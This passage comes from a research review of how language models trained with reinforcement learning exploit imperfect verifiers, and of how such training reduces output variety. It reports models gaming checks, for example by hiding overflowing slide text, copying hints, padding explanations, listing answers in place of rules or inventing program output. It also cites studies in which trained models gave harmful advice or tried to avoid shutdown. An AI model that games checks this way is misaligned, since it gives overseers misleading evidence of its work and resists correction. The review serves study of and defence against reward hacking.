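| Accepted errors, $pq$ | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Correct outputs, $p(1-q)$ | 0.45 | 0.42 |

In this example, the reward rises by 40% while correct output falls by about 7%. At any moment, correct output is falling if

$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the correct output lost as accepted errors replace good work among the passes, and the right side is the amount gained as more outputs pass. At the start of the example, $q$ would have to rise 1.8 times as fast as $p$ for correct output to fall. By the end, 0.86 times as fast would be enough. If both numbers rose steadily, with $q$ always rising 1.5 times as fast as $p$, correct output would first edge up to about 0.454 and then decline. An early test against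 true quality would therefore have been reassuring.

The hacked share itself doesn't always grow. Moya and colleagues divide outputs into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, they calculate a vector $\bar s$, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the log-probability of that group fastest. The hacked share grows if

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0$$

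They call the term with $q$ hack bias. It is never negative, because accepted errors earn reward in proportion to how common they are and so help to reinforce themselves. They call the other term leakage, which is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. This could happen on slides if a model being trained to fit text on the page learned to hide the overflow more easily than to shorten the text.

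For example, suppose a very small model can produce only three slides, one good, one cropped and one that fails the check, with a separate adjustable weight for each. Leakage is −1 and the squared distance is 2, so the condition becomes $2q>1$. Training therefore increases the lead of whichever of the two passing slides is already more common.

Real models share parameters between outputs, so accepted errors can also grow from a smaller share. In one of the team's simulations, $q$ started at 0.3 and grew, while correct output rose at first and then fell. When $q$ started at 0.5, correct output fell throughout the recorded period. When it started at 0.1, both reward and correct output rose.

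The analysis assumes a fixed verifier that either accepts or rejects each output and never rejects a correct one. A rule against overlap sometimes does reject correct layouts. The analysis also models training as smooth, exact optimization without random sampling, and it assumes every output is either correct or incorrect, which suits computer code better than posters.

### What the training record can't show

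Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record can't reveal accepted errors if its only information about correctness is the verifier's verdicts. This holds even if the record includes every prompt, output, reward, probability and gradient. Suppose a third of the slides that pass a check have hidden text at the bottom. If readers don't need the text, all the slides are fine, but if they do, a third of the passes are errors. Training would run identically in both cases, because only the verifier's verdicts affect the updates. Any alarm based on the record would therefore go off equally often in both.

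For the same reason, no automatic correction that uses only the record is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct output. The same change could remove errors or good work, depending on how the record is interpreted. A KL penalty adds no information about correctness, so it has the same limitation.

The proof concerns guarantees, so a record may still contain strong hints for someone who knows what good work looks like. When answers shrank to a few words under countable constraints, the reward did not reveal the problem, but anyone who expected a full answer would have noticed it. In the proof's terms, that expectation is additional information about correctness.

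### What audits add

An audit establishes whether an accepted output is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the training itself. Their method finds the parameter change that would make the audited errors less likely, then removes any part of it that would affect the acceptance rate. Every accepted output is either correct or an error, so if the acceptance rate stays the same, making errors less likely makes correct outputs more likely. This improvement is guaranteed only if the correction outweighs the reward's push towards errors and the audits cover all the errors the model produces. Partial coverage can still work if the audited errors are similar enough to the rest.

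The team tested the method on a small language model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of answers to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the team audited every accepted output, and 95.2% when it audited a quarter.

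The puzzles have known answers, so a program could do the auditing, but creative work would need people. AeSlides generated about 50,000 slides in one training run, so auditing a quarter of the passes would mean checking up to 12,500 slides. Checking that many would take about 1,800 hours at the pace of the project's annotators, but they labelled slides in detail, and a simple yes-or-no judgment would be quicker.

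A small random audit is more practical and can at least estimate $q$. If people find 20 errors among 200 accepted slides, the hacked share is probably between about 6% and 15%. Repeating the audit during training would show whether that share was growing.

### Training against an exact score

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the gap between score and quality directly, on a task whose true score a program can compute. Their 4-billion-parameter model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and the program lists every smallest set of features that determines the decision. The true score rewards an explanation for citing the features that matter and leaving out the rest.

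The team then trained copies of the model on weakened versions of this score. All copies started with a true score of 0.731. The middle column shows how often, before training, each reward gave the higher score to the worse of two test explanations, with ties counted as half. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two training runs.

| Training reward | Wrong preferences | True score after training |
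|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Correct decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| No necessary feature is missing | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Exact score, each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Exact score, each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact score, each feature misread 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |

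The reward in the third row encouraged padding, because citing every feature is always enough to settle the decision. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. In the first run with this reward, the proxy score reached 0.940 on new requests while the true score fell to 0.667. When the reward checked only the decision, nearly every output was right, so tied scores left 137 of the 150 updates with no training signal.

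When a Claude Haiku model judged which features an explanation cited, the trained model reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact score. Before training, this judge had scored the worse explanation higher in only 9% of comparisons. The padding came from a rule that computed exactly what its designers had specified, so learned scorers aren't necessarily more dangerous than rules.

The size of the loss is uncertain. In the original runs, training on the reward for sufficient features produced a true score 0.218 lower than training on the exact score. In ten later runs with other models and software, the loss was only 0.017 to 0.096, and it exceeded two standard errors in seven. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference between the original and later runs, but none accounted for it.

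### Lists in place of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in some verifiers for logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains, states which ones travel east, and asks for a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". A verifier that tests the answer only on those trains will also accept a list of the eastbound trains' names. The team therefore renamed the trains and tested the same answer again, because a real rule still works after the renaming and a list of the old names doesn't.

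They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with each check as its reward. Under the weaker check, scores on both checks rose together for about 250 steps, then the training reward kept climbing while the score on the renamed puzzles levelled off. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained on the stricter check because, as with the slide exploits, changing the measurement removed the incentive to exploit the check.

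Some released models also gave lists. GPT-5 mini did so on more than 80 of 1,000 puzzles at its highest reasoning effort and on none at its lowest. Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to training on verifiable rewards, because eight models that they believe had no such training produced none. The controlled experiment is better evidence, because here they had to infer how OpenAI trained its models, and two models known to have had this training also produced no lists.

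### Tests that let wrong programs through

The errors in these experiments came from checks that researchers had weakened or chosen for their loopholes. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors already present in a widely used set of programming tasks. The tasks come with about three tests each, and another project had written about a hundred extra tests for each. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the tasks, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the extra tests. Zhang chose the main analysis before collecting the data.

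With the original tests, the model earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but on new tasks it did only 0.20 points worse than the model trained on the extra tests (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The extra reward was therefore mostly measurement error, and the model lost little or no ability. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned reward but failed the extra tests. About half were actually wrong. Most of the others failed for different reasons, such as an extra test rejecting a correct program.

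In Moya and colleagues' terms, $p$ rose while $q$ stayed roughly flat, so correct output rose too. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and training didn't make them a larger share of the accepted programs. Zhang could predict where the errors would occur by sampling 16 programs per task before training and estimating how often the original tests accepted a failing program. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the errors that later earned reward. The results cover only small models and 400 training steps, and Zhang doesn't claim they extend further.

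Accepted errors took over in some experiments but not in this one, probably in part because those experiments let a single habit pass the check on every task. Copying the hint, citing every feature and listing the trains all work across many prompts, so success on one prompt reinforces the same behaviour on the others. A program that passes three weak tests on one task usually doesn't help on another. In the largest persistent group of wrong programs that Zhang examined, all 55 were different. Most of the design exploits resemble the reusable habits, since hidden text or a textured background can raise the score of almost any slide.

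### Random and systematic errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can tolerate many random errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs and, with a fixed probability, reversed the test results for a whole group of outputs. Average scores on separate problems stayed within one percentage point of error-free training at every rate they tried up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. Scores fell substantially at 40%. These results are somewhat uncertain because the test had only 90 problems, and the interval at 20% allows for a loss of 2.9 points.

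The mathematics explains much of this tolerance. Reversing a group's results turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, the average advantage is

$$(1-\varepsilon)A+\varepsilon(-A)=(1-2\varepsilon)A$$

At an error rate of 20%, the average is $0.6A$, so the signal is weaker but still points the right way.

This only works because the groups to reverse are chosen at random each time. But if a layout program misreads the height of pages with hidden text, it makes the same error on every such page, and the error always raises the page's score. More training can't average that out, and it gives the model more chances to learn to exploit the error.

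Plesner and colleagues note that their random errors don't represent persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with judge models, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With the smaller judge, the real score later fell while the judge's reward kept rising. They did only one training run with each judge, but the decline looks more like reward hacking than noise.

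Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added specific errors to an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker:

| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower progress, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final result |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Levels off too low |
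| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The two words had different effects because the model used them differently. It added "Certainly" to the start of an ordinary solution and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. When it used "python", it wrote something resembling a computer program and then made up the output. The team found that a false acceptance is most damaging when the behaviour it rewards is already common and usually leads to wrong answers.

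A verifier's overall error rate can be a poor guide to how well training will turn out. In one test, a verifier that accepted approximate answers on only one side of the correct value made fewer errors at the start of training than one that accepted them on both sides. But the final result was worse, probably because the model learned to guess consistently high or low.

False rejections did less harm. Even when the checker rejected every answer it identified as English, the models eventually learned the arithmetic. One switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. A model can nearly always rewrite a correct sum in a form that the checker accepts, but it can't do this with a headline that is meant to cross a photograph. A rule against overlap would therefore discourage that design.

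Egashira and colleagues also tried using the perfect checker for some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten prevented most of the loss when accuracy would otherwise have levelled off, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it on every second step. Occasional audits may therefore be enough to correct a mild fault but not a severe one.

### Whether gaming a score spreads

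A model that learns to game a harmless score might also behave worse elsewhere. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues tested this by training several models to imitate more than a thousand examples of gaming on short, harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple programs. Afterwards, the models also gamed scores in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. The largest model, GPT-4.1, sometimes gave harmful advice or tried to avoid being shut down, although the training examples contained neither. The team called the evidence preliminary and said more realistic training tasks were needed to confirm it.

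*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (2025) describes a related experiment with 8,993 machine-written tasks, in which training on exploits that caused minor harm greatly increased exploits that caused serious harm. The prompts included how the reward would be calculated and enough information for the model to work out whether an exploit could succeed.

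Both studies trained models to imitate examples of gaming, whereas a slide model finds an exploit by trial and error, usually without any description of the score. Zhang cites evidence from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that hacking learned through reinforcement learning can also lead to broader misbehaviour. But Zhang suggests that this effect depends on the behaviour resembling cheating, which a wrong program that looks honest does not. A textured slide background may not resemble cheating either, in which case training on a flawed layout score would be less likely to affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

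## Whether training on a score reduces variety

Even if a score ranked every poster correctly, a model trained on it could make the same poster every time. A client who asked for five options would then get the same design five times. An ordinary reward does nothing to prevent this, although reinforcement learning isn't designed to produce it.

### Expected reward and the KL penalty

Training maximises the expected reward, which is the average reward across the model's outputs, weighted by each output's probability. If two posters both score 0.8, the average is 0.8 whether the model alternates between them or always makes the first. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that under a pass-or-fail score, every model whose outputs all pass gets the maximum expected reward, even if it always gives the same answer.

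A KL penalty breaks the tie. When training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$, the best possible model gives output $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two outputs, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

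Two outputs with equal scores therefore keep their starting probability ratio, while for outputs with different scores the ratio changes exponentially with the difference. Suppose a model can make three posters, where A and B score 0.8 and C scores 1.0. The last column is the exponential of the entropy, which would be 3 if the three posters were equally likely and 1 if one were certain.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | Effective number of posters |
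|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 2.45 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2.82 |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.65 |
| $\beta=0.02$ | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A stays twice as likely as B throughout. With $\beta=0.1$, training increases variety because it makes a previously rare poster more likely. With $\beta=0.02$, C's lead of 0.2 multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the other two almost disappear. If C scored higher only because of a quirk in the scoring program, the model would have lost two good posters without any gain in quality.

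GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that a weak penalty makes collapse the correct solution to the problem developers have set. At $\beta=0.001$, a lead of just 0.01 would have the same effect as C's lead in the last row. The formula is only a rough guide to real training runs because they usually stop well short of the optimum and because GRPO rescales the rewards in every group.

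GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good outputs that start out rare. With $\beta=0.1$, adding $0.1\ln 2\approx 0.07$ to B's reward would make it as likely as A. They report that their method increased variety without lowering quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

A stronger KL penalty also increases variety. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.075 made outputs more varied but lowered their reward-model scores. The AeSlides team accepted a similar tradeoff when it kept the penalty to stop its model from falling back on a few templates.

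### When one answer is easier to learn than many

Ideally, training on a pass-or-fail score would eliminate a model's failing outputs and leave the relative probabilities of its valid outputs unchanged. Dymetman argues that a language model may be unable to learn this distribution but can easily learn to repeat one valid output. Training the model to pass more often then pushes it towards repetition.

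Training on a score reduced variety in a very small example. The task is to write three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. The model chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so the first digit can't directly affect its choice of the last. With $\beta=0.2$, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and with $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone.

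The model's short memory can't fully explain that last step, because the model could have passed every time with a mixture of 000, 010 and 020, and the KL penalty would have favoured the right mixture over 000 alone. The path that training took must also have contributed. Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

### Three meanings of variety

The client with five identical posters is missing variety within one prompt. To measure this variety, researchers sample the same prompt many times and compare the results. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts distinct final answers to mathematics problems. For text, a common method converts each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the distances between pairs. The Vendi score uses the similarities between embeddings to estimate an effective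 number of different outputs.

A fall in these measures isn't always a loss, since a model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore calculates the effective number only among correct outputs.

Variety across prompts is separate from variety among outputs for the same prompt. One slide model might offer ten layouts for each request but use the same ten for every subject. Another might always return the same slide for a given request but design a different layout for each subject. To tell these models apart, a developer can take one output from each of many prompts and compare the layouts, ignoring the text, which will differ anyway.

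Similarity to a human corpus is different again. This is what FID measures, although the floor-plan study labelled it "Diversity".

Measuring similarity also requires a fair baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to the same open-ended requests. The 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average, which the paper treats as evidence that models converge on the same ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the paper used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question, though some remained under a stricter comparison. They also found that changing the prompt, which takes much less compute than retraining, reliably increased variety.

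### Where language models lose variety

Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of the loss of variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared published versions of OLMo 3 from successive stages of training. The study drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and averaged the embedding distances.

| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Think version | Instruct version |
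|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | −62% | −38% |
| Learning from preference pairs | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of the base model's variety. The Think version lost most of its variety earlier, while learning to imitate answers from only two other models. Its variety then rose slightly during reinforcement learning, even without a KL penalty, perhaps because there was little variety left to lose.

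Some losses were much larger than the averages suggest. In the Instruct version, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on grade-school word problems. The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety in stories, but judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. None of their rewards scored creative writing, so the study can't show what a story reward would do.

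### Rewarding a set of outputs

A developer can put variety into the reward by scoring several outputs together. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, score a set of $n$ outputs as

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r(y_i)\right)\times d(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

where $d$ measures how different the outputs are. Because the two factors are multiplied, a set of identical successes scores poorly, and so does a varied set of failures. Their method, Polychromic PPO, gives every member of a set the same advantage.

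*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to language models. A judge model sorts the attempts at a prompt into clusters by strategy, and $d$ is the number of clusters in a set, divided by $n$. An attempt's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

Suppose a model makes two sound grid slides, one sound timeline slide and one broken slide, and the algorithm scores every pair. The two grids score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while a grid and the timeline score 1 × 1 = 1.

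| Slide | Reward | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, scored in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, grid | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| B, grid | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| C, timeline | 1 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| D, new design, broken | 0 | −1.73 | −0.17 |

GRPO reinforces all three sound slides equally, but the set-based version reinforces only the timeline. If C were a third grid, every pair would score 0.5, and training would no longer discourage the broken slide. With sets of three, training would slightly reinforce it. Orney and colleagues want this effect, because an unfamiliar approach to a mathematics problem may fail several times before it works. A slide developer might prefer to count variety only among slides that pass the validity gate.

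Hamid and colleagues first tested the method on agents that follow instructions in a grid of rooms, where two routes count as different if they visit different rooms. On the simplest task, the success rate was 34.2% before reinforcement learning, 46.2% with ordinary PPO and 80.2% with Polychromic PPO. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, reached 73.0%, so PPO was a weak baseline on this task.

Another of their experiments is closer to design work because the task has many correct answers. A model had to name triangles in networks it had memorised. Training with ordinary PPO gave the model a larger share of valid answers but reduced the number of distinct triangles it found. With polychromic PPO, the model found more distinct triangles than the untrained model, and its share of valid answers was slightly lower than with ordinary PPO.

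Poly-EPO had similar success in mathematics. The number of different successful strategies per problem began to fall after about 200 steps under GRPO but kept rising under Poly-EPO. Once each model had 32 attempts at a problem, the untrained model solved more test problems than the GRPO model did. Poly-EPO improved on the share solved by up to 20%. In two artificial tasks with unlimited valid solutions, GRPO quickly settled on one strategy, while Poly-EPO found more than five times as many.

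### Graphs built to constraints

Poly-EPO needs a judge model to decide which solutions differ, but a program can decide this for some outputs. A student project at Stanford tested this on requests such as a connected graph with six nodes, seven edges and no triangles. A program checked the constraints and compared the graphs in each GRPO group using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of two graphs' combined edges that appear in both.

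The reward was 1 for a correct graph, plus 0.3 times the graph's average distance from the other well-formed graphs in its group. The table gives results on the harder requests. "Solved" means at least one of 16 attempts was correct, and "distinct" is the share of correct graphs with different structures. In the bottom row, the figures for new requests are averages of four runs.

| | Solved, training requests | Solved, new requests | Distinct, training requests | Distinct, new requests |
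|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.840 | 1.000 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.815 | 0.857 |
| With distance bonus | 0.933 | 0.531 | 0.938 | 0.825 |

The bonus worked on the requests used in training but made little difference on new ones. There were only eight new hard requests, so the fall from 0.750 to 0.500 is a difference of two requests. With a bonus weight of 1.0 instead of 0.3, the solved share on training requests dropped to 0.733, probably because the model could get too much reward for unusual graphs that broke the constraints.

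### Gaming a diversity score

A model can also increase the Jaccard distance without producing a new structure, by renumbering the nodes. For example, the paths 1–2–3–4 and 2–4–1–3 have the same structure but share no edges, so their distance is 1, the maximum. The project's final evaluation compared structures, so renumbering would not have improved those results. A floor-plan score would have a similar problem if it counted a mirrored plan as a new one.

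Average distance can be a misleading measure of variety even when the differences between outputs are real. Four outputs spread evenly on a line from 0 to 1 have an average pairwise distance of 0.56. With two at each end, the average rises to 0.67, although there are only two different outputs. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports this clustering in a model trained to recommend a city to visit. Under ordinary GRPO, the model kept naming the same city. When a reward for average distance was added, two cities dominated.

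They replaced the average with the determinant of the matrix of similarities between outputs. For two outputs with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, which is zero when the outputs are identical. In a larger set, a single duplicate makes the determinant zero, although in training they used a smoothed version that never quite reaches zero. The model then recommended a much wider range of cities. But a model can game the determinant too. On mathematics problems with a reward only for the final answer, a model answered correctly and then added random text to make its responses look different. The team used a reward model for those problems instead.

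Scores based on wording are especially easy to satisfy. In the OLMo 3 comparison, the Think version's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in variety of wording but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in variety of meaning. In Poly-EPO's polynomial task, any new pair of numbers that solves an equation counts as a new strategy, so a model can score well by substituting 1, 2 and 3 into the same formula. Orney and colleagues warn that a model could also learn to exploit the judge that does the clustering.

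Several methods limit how much a model can gain this way. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct answers. *GARDO* (2025), a method for image generators, multiplies the advantage by a diversity score instead of adding a bonus, so that strangeness doesn't help a poor image. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards diversity only above a quality threshold set for each prompt, and it penalises excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting. It also measures each response's distance to its nearest neighbour instead of the average distance, so each response in the two pairs of duplicates in the example on the line scores zero.

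These safeguards still rely on the quality score. If a model can pass the quality check with hidden text, it can earn diversity credit for hiding it in several ways.

### Quality-diversity search and game levels

Researchers searched for sets of good, varied solutions long before they trained language models this way. In MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, the user chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid. For melodies, the features might be the number of different pitches and the share of large leaps. The program repeatedly alters a stored melody, finds the new melody's cell, and keeps it if it scores higher than the melody already there.

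A melody competes only with others in its cell, so one high scorer can't displace melodies in other cells. But the search ensures variety only in the chosen features, and two cells may still hold tunes that sound almost the same. The search also produces a collection of outputs, not a model that can respond to a new request. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), in which language models rewrite computer programs, stores its candidates in a database partly inspired by MAP-Elites. *Forty Shades of Blue* applies the aim of quality-diversity search to training the language model itself.

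Game level design was an early use of programmatic rewards. In *PCGRL* (2020), Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues trained an agent to edit a level tile by tile, rewarding changes that brought the level closer to stated goals, such as having exactly one player and a long enough path to the exit. *PCGRLLM* (2025) used a language model to write the reward function for this kind of generator.

An agent that could replace every tile might learn to build the same level each time. PCGRL therefore started each level from a random arrangement and limited the share of tiles the agent could change, so different starts led to different levels. A slide model has no random arrangement to start from, so its variety for a given prompt comes only from the random choice of tokens. Training on a score can make those choices more predictable.
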